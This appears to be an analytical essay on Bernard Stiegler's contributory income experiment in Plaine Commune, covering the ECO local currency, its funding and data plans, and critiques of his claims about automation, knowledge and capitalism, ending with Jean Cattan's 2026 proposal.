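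Rewards are difficult to fund in a local currency. French law requires the operator to keep a euro in the bank for every unit that members buy, so that members can get their money back if the currency closes. When a member pays in €10 for 10 ecos, her own euros back them. If she earns 10 ecos for getting a toaster repaired, someone else has to supply the €10. IRI hoped to get some of this money from public bodies by showing them the social and environmental benefits. In practice, most of it came from a charity, the Fondation de France.

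ECO recommended about fifty actions to its members and paid for six of them. According to IRI, these were some of the rewards:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Having an electrical appliance professionally repaired | 10 ecos |
| Joining a litter collection | 7 ecos |
| Taking part in a cycle of contributory cooking | 5 ecos |
| Buying minimalist hygiene and beauty products | 5 ecos |
| Eating a vegetarian dish at a member restaurant | 5 ecos |

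Only the cooking clearly involves capacitation. Someone who pays a professional to repair her toaster helps preserve his knowledge but gains none herself. The payments were also tiny. A member would have had to complete 230 cooking cycles to earn €1,150, the average monthly benefit for performing-arts workers. And because ECO paid for each act separately, Gorz's objection to conditional payment applies more strongly to ECO than to the original design.

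The currency had 650 individual members and 105 professional ones, with nearly 27,000 ecos in circulation. Members made about 50 transactions a week, averaging 10.75 ecos each. At that rate they spent roughly 28,000 ecos a year, so the average eco changed hands about once a year. Use rose to more than 200 transactions a week before Christmas 2024, perhaps because of a gift-card scheme that IRI lists among that year's operations. The Basque currency, the eusko, had about 5,000 individual members and covered some 75% of its running costs from subscriptions, but that was after ten years, longer than ECO ran.

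It also organised some useful local production. In one trial, a second-hand centre collected more than 15 kg of donated sheets, and a sewing workshop turned them into washable caps for Villetaneuse's canteen staff, who had been using disposable plastic ones. Schemes like this need a coordinator, and the money for that ran out when Solideo's funding ended. The committee that ran ECO held its last general meeting on 20 June 2025 and went into liquidation on 18 December. Ithake, the company that developed the app, also went into liquidation.

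### Did the companies benefit?

Solange Manche accused the project of serving its corporate partners, Orange and Dassault Systèmes. Both were involved from the start because the government named them in the mandate. Dassault sells 3D design software, so it also had an obvious interest in one of the early studies, which was about building information modelling, where architects and builders share a digital model of a building.

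IRI's later work offers little support for the charge against these two companies. When it wanted teenagers to design in 3D, it chose free software that anyone can copy. The funders it names for this later work are mostly public bodies and foundations, such as the Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned investor, and the Fondation de France. If large companies had expected to profit from the programme, they would also have had a reason to co-finance the 2019 bid.

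Manche's concern applies better to other partners. In 2019, IRI worked on a study for Airbus about the data and computer models behind the mobility hub. ECO's app was to collect data on what residents bought and how they travelled. IRI listed using that data, with the help of a platform designed by Ithake, among the possible ways to fund the rewards. The ECO committee was to act as a "data cooperative" and set the conditions for using the data. But its founders were IRI, Plaine Commune and Odyssée, and IRI was its first chair, so residents would not have been in control at first. These plans show how a contributory project could end up trading in its members' data, which Stiegler had criticised commercial platforms for doing, but they don't show that any company made money from it. The agreements with Orange and Dassault would be the best evidence of what each side gave and received.

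### Where the programme stands in 2026

The ten years announced in 2016 have now passed. The clinic was still meeting in December 2025, En Veille has its own members and plans, and IRI has started to design a similar clinic for people distressed by the arrival of AI at work. IRI is also following related experiments elsewhere, including one in Strasbourg and an "ecological transition income" in the upper Aude valley in southern France.

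Most of the programme's evidence is about its workshops. In 2022, IRI began documenting its experience and considering how to evaluate it, with help from Antonella Corsani, who co-wrote *Intermittents et précaires*. EPURE may show whether parents can help other parents reduce their children's screen time. But no one can evaluate how a contributory income affects people's learning, health or job prospects until someone receives one.

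IRI now wants to spend less on running a currency and more on capacitation and on a fund to support participants. It is looking for money from Plaine Commune, the department and the town of Saint-Denis. The fund is meant to pay people for work outside employment, but IRI has concluded that, until Parliament changes the law, the fund would have to pay them through employment contracts, with social security contributions. Their hours might be declared on a platform like the one French households use for cleaners and childminders.

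## How well does the argument for it stand up?

Contributory income itself has not been trialled, so the case for it still rests on Stiegler's reasoning. He expected automation to shrink employment. He and IRI thought knowledge-rich activities would survive, and he believed reformers could change a profit-making economy from within.

### Did the jobs disappear?

The best-known forecast came from two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at risk within a decade or two. Stiegler used the figure but credited it only to their university, as Solange Manche notes in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*. IRI's report for 2017/18 relied on a forecast by the consultancy Roland Berger that France would lose three million jobs within ten years. When Stiegler presented the Plaine Commune programme at a left-wing festival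 in September 2016, the debate turned to a World Economic Forum forecast that five million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2020. According to Ferreira's *For a “disruption, European style”* (2016), Stiegler told the audience to treat such figures with caution but called the decline of employment "absolutely certain".

Frey and Osborne assessed whether digital technology could replace the people in 702 occupations. Stiegler's interviewer, Kyrou (2017), pointed out in *Réinventer le travail sans l'emploi* that they had not studied actual replacements, which are usually partial. Estimates of the share of French jobs at risk ranged from 9% to Roland Berger's 42%. The low estimates are too reassuring because they count a job as safe if it includes one major task that a machine can't easily do, such as dealing with customers. Jean-Claude Seys, president of the think tank that published Kyrou's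 essay, observed in its foreword that if ten people each lose 30% of their tasks, their employer can reorganise the remaining work among seven.

The ten years covered by Roland Berger's forecast ended in 2024. According to INSEE, the national statistics office, France then had around two million more employees than in 2014, and unemployment had fallen from about 10% to a little over 7%. Subsidised apprenticeships account for part of the increase. Three million jobs may still have disappeared if new ones more than replaced them, but Stiegler's argument depends on a fall in total employment, because he thought that wages would no longer buy what industry produced. The World Economic Forum's forecast was never strong evidence of such a fall. The five million lost jobs it predicted are less than 0.2% of the world's total, and the pandemic destroyed far more in 2020.

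Following the economic historian Aaron Benanav, Manche blames weak labour markets on slow growth rather than automation. Seys's foreword contains the arithmetic. If output per worker rises by 1.8% a year, the economy has to grow by 1.8% a year to keep employment level. If it grows by 3%, employment rises by about 12% over ten years. If it grows by 1%, employment falls by nearly 8%, although the machines are the same in both cases. In Manche's summary of Benanav, growth slowed after the United States shared its technology with Germany and Japan during the Cold War. More producers then competed for the same markets, and firms cut long-term investment.

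French figures fit part of this explanation. Output per worker was lower in 2023 than in 2019, and it should have risen if machines had been replacing people on a large scale. But the economy added jobs while growing slowly, so slow growth doesn't always mean a shortage of jobs. Manche's other evidence is weaker. She notes that the countries with the most robots also have the largest trade surpluses, and concludes that robots help to preserve jobs. But countries can't all run a surplus, and a German factory that wins orders because of its robots may put a French one out of business.

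In December 2021, Manche wrote that self-driving vehicles were very unlikely to appear "during our lifetimes". But Waymo had already opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and it now runs in several American cities. Sceptics can no longer argue that such machines won't work, though they can still dispute how many people employers will replace with them.

Early research on generative AI gives some support to each side. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by more than a tenth, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming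 and customer service. Older workers in those occupations had largely kept their jobs.

Both studies describe the effects of much weaker models than those now on sale, so they cannot rule out larger losses. Stiegler was wrong to call the decline certain in 2016, but it is now a serious possibility. The American result also supports his concern about knowledge, because people learn much of a trade in their first jobs.

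### Is knowledge safe from automation?

IRI maintained that only activities based on practising and sharing knowledge would escape automation. It credited Oxford and MIT with showing that the jobs under threat were those that no longer involved knowledge. The claim follows from Stiegler's idea of knowledge. A violinist spends years making her movements automatic, and becomes an artist when she uses them to play something unexpected that no one else would have produced. For Stiegler, knowledge always includes this capacity to depart from a routine, which he called "dis-automatization". He therefore rejected the claim by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, that big data had made theory unnecessary. Stiegler thought that a system limited to its own calculations was closed and would eventually destroy itself.

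Kyrou's essay already contained evidence against IRI's version of the claim. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that machines could easily take over 78% of physical work in predictable surroundings, but only about a quarter in unpredictable ones such as building sites. A company can replace a telephone salesman more easily than a cleaner who dusts around ornaments. The cleaner's job is harder to automate because the shelves are cluttered, and this would be just as true if she had dusted in the same way for twenty years.

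IRI's report also lists education, medicine and law among the fields where automation threatens jobs. IRI could answer that the threatened jobs in these fields had lost their knowledge. But that would make the argument circular, because any job a machine takes over would count as one without knowledge.

AI systems now produce the kind of novelty that IRI thought only people could produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs, tests them and keeps altering the best ones. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the usual comparison. People chose the problem and defined a correct answer, but nobody gave the system the method. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write a large share of new software. Human inventors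 also start from what others have done, which weakens the possible defence of Stiegler that AI systems only recombine what people have written.

The part of the theory about people still holds, since mathematicians learn nothing from a proof that no one studies. There is also some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one growth in 28% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, but a fall is what Stiegler's theory would predict.

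The contributory income would pay people while they learn, and AI gives society more reason to do this if fewer people will learn by earning a living. But contributors also need accredited employers to hire them for what they know, and an employer who wants only the result may prefer a machine. A cooperative garage might still hire a street mechanic who has learned to repair electric motors, but someone who has learned to write simple software might not find work unless the employer or the taxpayer is willing to pay a person to do what a machine does more cheaply.

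### Profit and class

Stiegler's Marxist critics thought he had not addressed why a profit-making economy would pay for his proposals. Tom Bunyard (2012), in *Technoreformism*, accused him of an "effectively classless view of capitalism". Stiegler blamed the pursuit of profit for the manipulation of people's desires, yet he hoped that a better capitalism would revive those desires and support a contributory economy. Bunyard thought Stiegler was choosing "good" capitalism over "bad" while leaving capitalism's foundations unchanged.

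Stiegler's remark that robots buy nothing gives no single company a reason to pay for a contributory income, which seriously weakens his argument about demand. If a company replaces 100 employees who each take home €2,000 a month, it saves at least €200,000 a month in wages. If those employees used to spend 1% of their pay on its products, it loses €2,000 a month in sales. Every company has the same reason to cut its own wage bill, even though all of them need customers with money. Total demand might not collapse anyway, because the owners could spend or invest what they save, though the former employees would still be poorer.

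Manche traces the problem to Stiegler's view of history, in which new technology drives economic change. Stiegler dated the industrial revolution from the meeting between James Watt and the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton. Manche replies, citing the historian Andreas Malm, that cheap labour decided the contest between steam and water power. Employers can even gain from automation without installing machines. Douglas Spencer recalls in *Proletarianisation isn’t working* (2018) that Ed Rensi, a former McDonald's executive, answered a campaign for a $15 minimum wage by warning that the increase would bring more automation.

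John Hutnyk, in *Proletarianisation* (2012), objected to Stiegler's broad use of the word "proletarian". If it applies to everyone, it no longer distinguishes between classes, regions or periods. In an interview with Ballast, *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »* (2019), Stiegler called even top managers proletarianized, because they no longer understood how everything worked. A manager and a warehouse worker may both obey software they don't understand, but the manager is more likely to have savings if the software replaces them. Spencer cites a 2014 study by Deloitte and Oxford University, which found that UK jobs paying less than £30,000 were nearly five times as likely to be automated as those paying over £100,000.

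Hutnyk also argues that Marx anticipated much of what Stiegler presented as new. Marx had already written that the means of production employ the worker, rather than the other way round, and that the factory brings workers together and prepares them to revolt. Stiegler kept Marx's account of workers losing their skills but made little use of his argument about revolt.

The charge that he neglected profit needs some qualification. Zechner and Rübner Hansen note in *Unchained melodies of the new proletariat* that he linked the economic crisis to a falling rate of profit, though he paid little attention to falling real wages. Lotz (2012) explains in *For a New Critique of Political Economy* that Stiegler also thought Marx could not have foreseen a capitalism centred on consumers' desires. This is a good reason to study losses of knowledge outside the factory, including among the well-off, but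 not to drop the older idea of class, because two people who lose the same knowledge can lose very different amounts of income.

Stiegler's best reply was practical. He told Ballast that the problem was the market, or a state that served it. He wanted to bring capitalism down for good, or to do something else in the meantime. He said that people, himself included, had been announcing its overthrow for 55 years and that it hadn't worked at all. A contributory income would suit that interim well enough, since it could help people without abolishing profit, as unemployment insurance already does.

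But even a modest reform needs people who will fight for it. French unions have repeatedly defended the performers' scheme against employers who wanted to cut it, yet Stiegler criticised unions for defending employment. Spencer, who otherwise sympathises with him, finds that *Automatic Society* doesn't explain how people would get from employment to work, or how they should respond to automation in their current jobs. This is a serious gap, because unionised employees are among the people best placed to win a contributory income.

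### Cattan's proposal of 2026

The idea has returned to French debate with an argument that doesn't depend on mass unemployment. In November 2026, Jean Cattan called for extending the intermittence scheme through a contributory income in *Repensons la société contributive, les temps l’exigent*. Cattan is secretary general of the Conseil national du numérique, France's national digital council. He was writing when parliament's agenda again included the Darcos bill, which would create a presumption that AI systems have used copyrighted works.

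Cattan objects that copyright pays only the handful of people already selected by a few broadcasters, publications, prizes and platforms. As AI multiplies content, he asks whether to pay for the finished work, for the time people need to think and create, or for the sharing of knowledge. He values the intermittence scheme because it gives people time to create in return for contributing to the cultural economy. But he thinks most of its beneficiaries are far too insecure, and he wants to improve the scheme as well as extend it. He cites Stiegler's conversation with Kyrou and thanks Alombert for the reference.

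This argument holds even if machines can create and most people keep their jobs. A musician needs time to develop her playing however many songs a program can generate. But she would have to work the 507 hours the scheme requires. If producers use AI to make films and programmes with fewer people, more performers and technicians will fall short. A higher benefit would not help them, so a reform would also have to change how people qualify.
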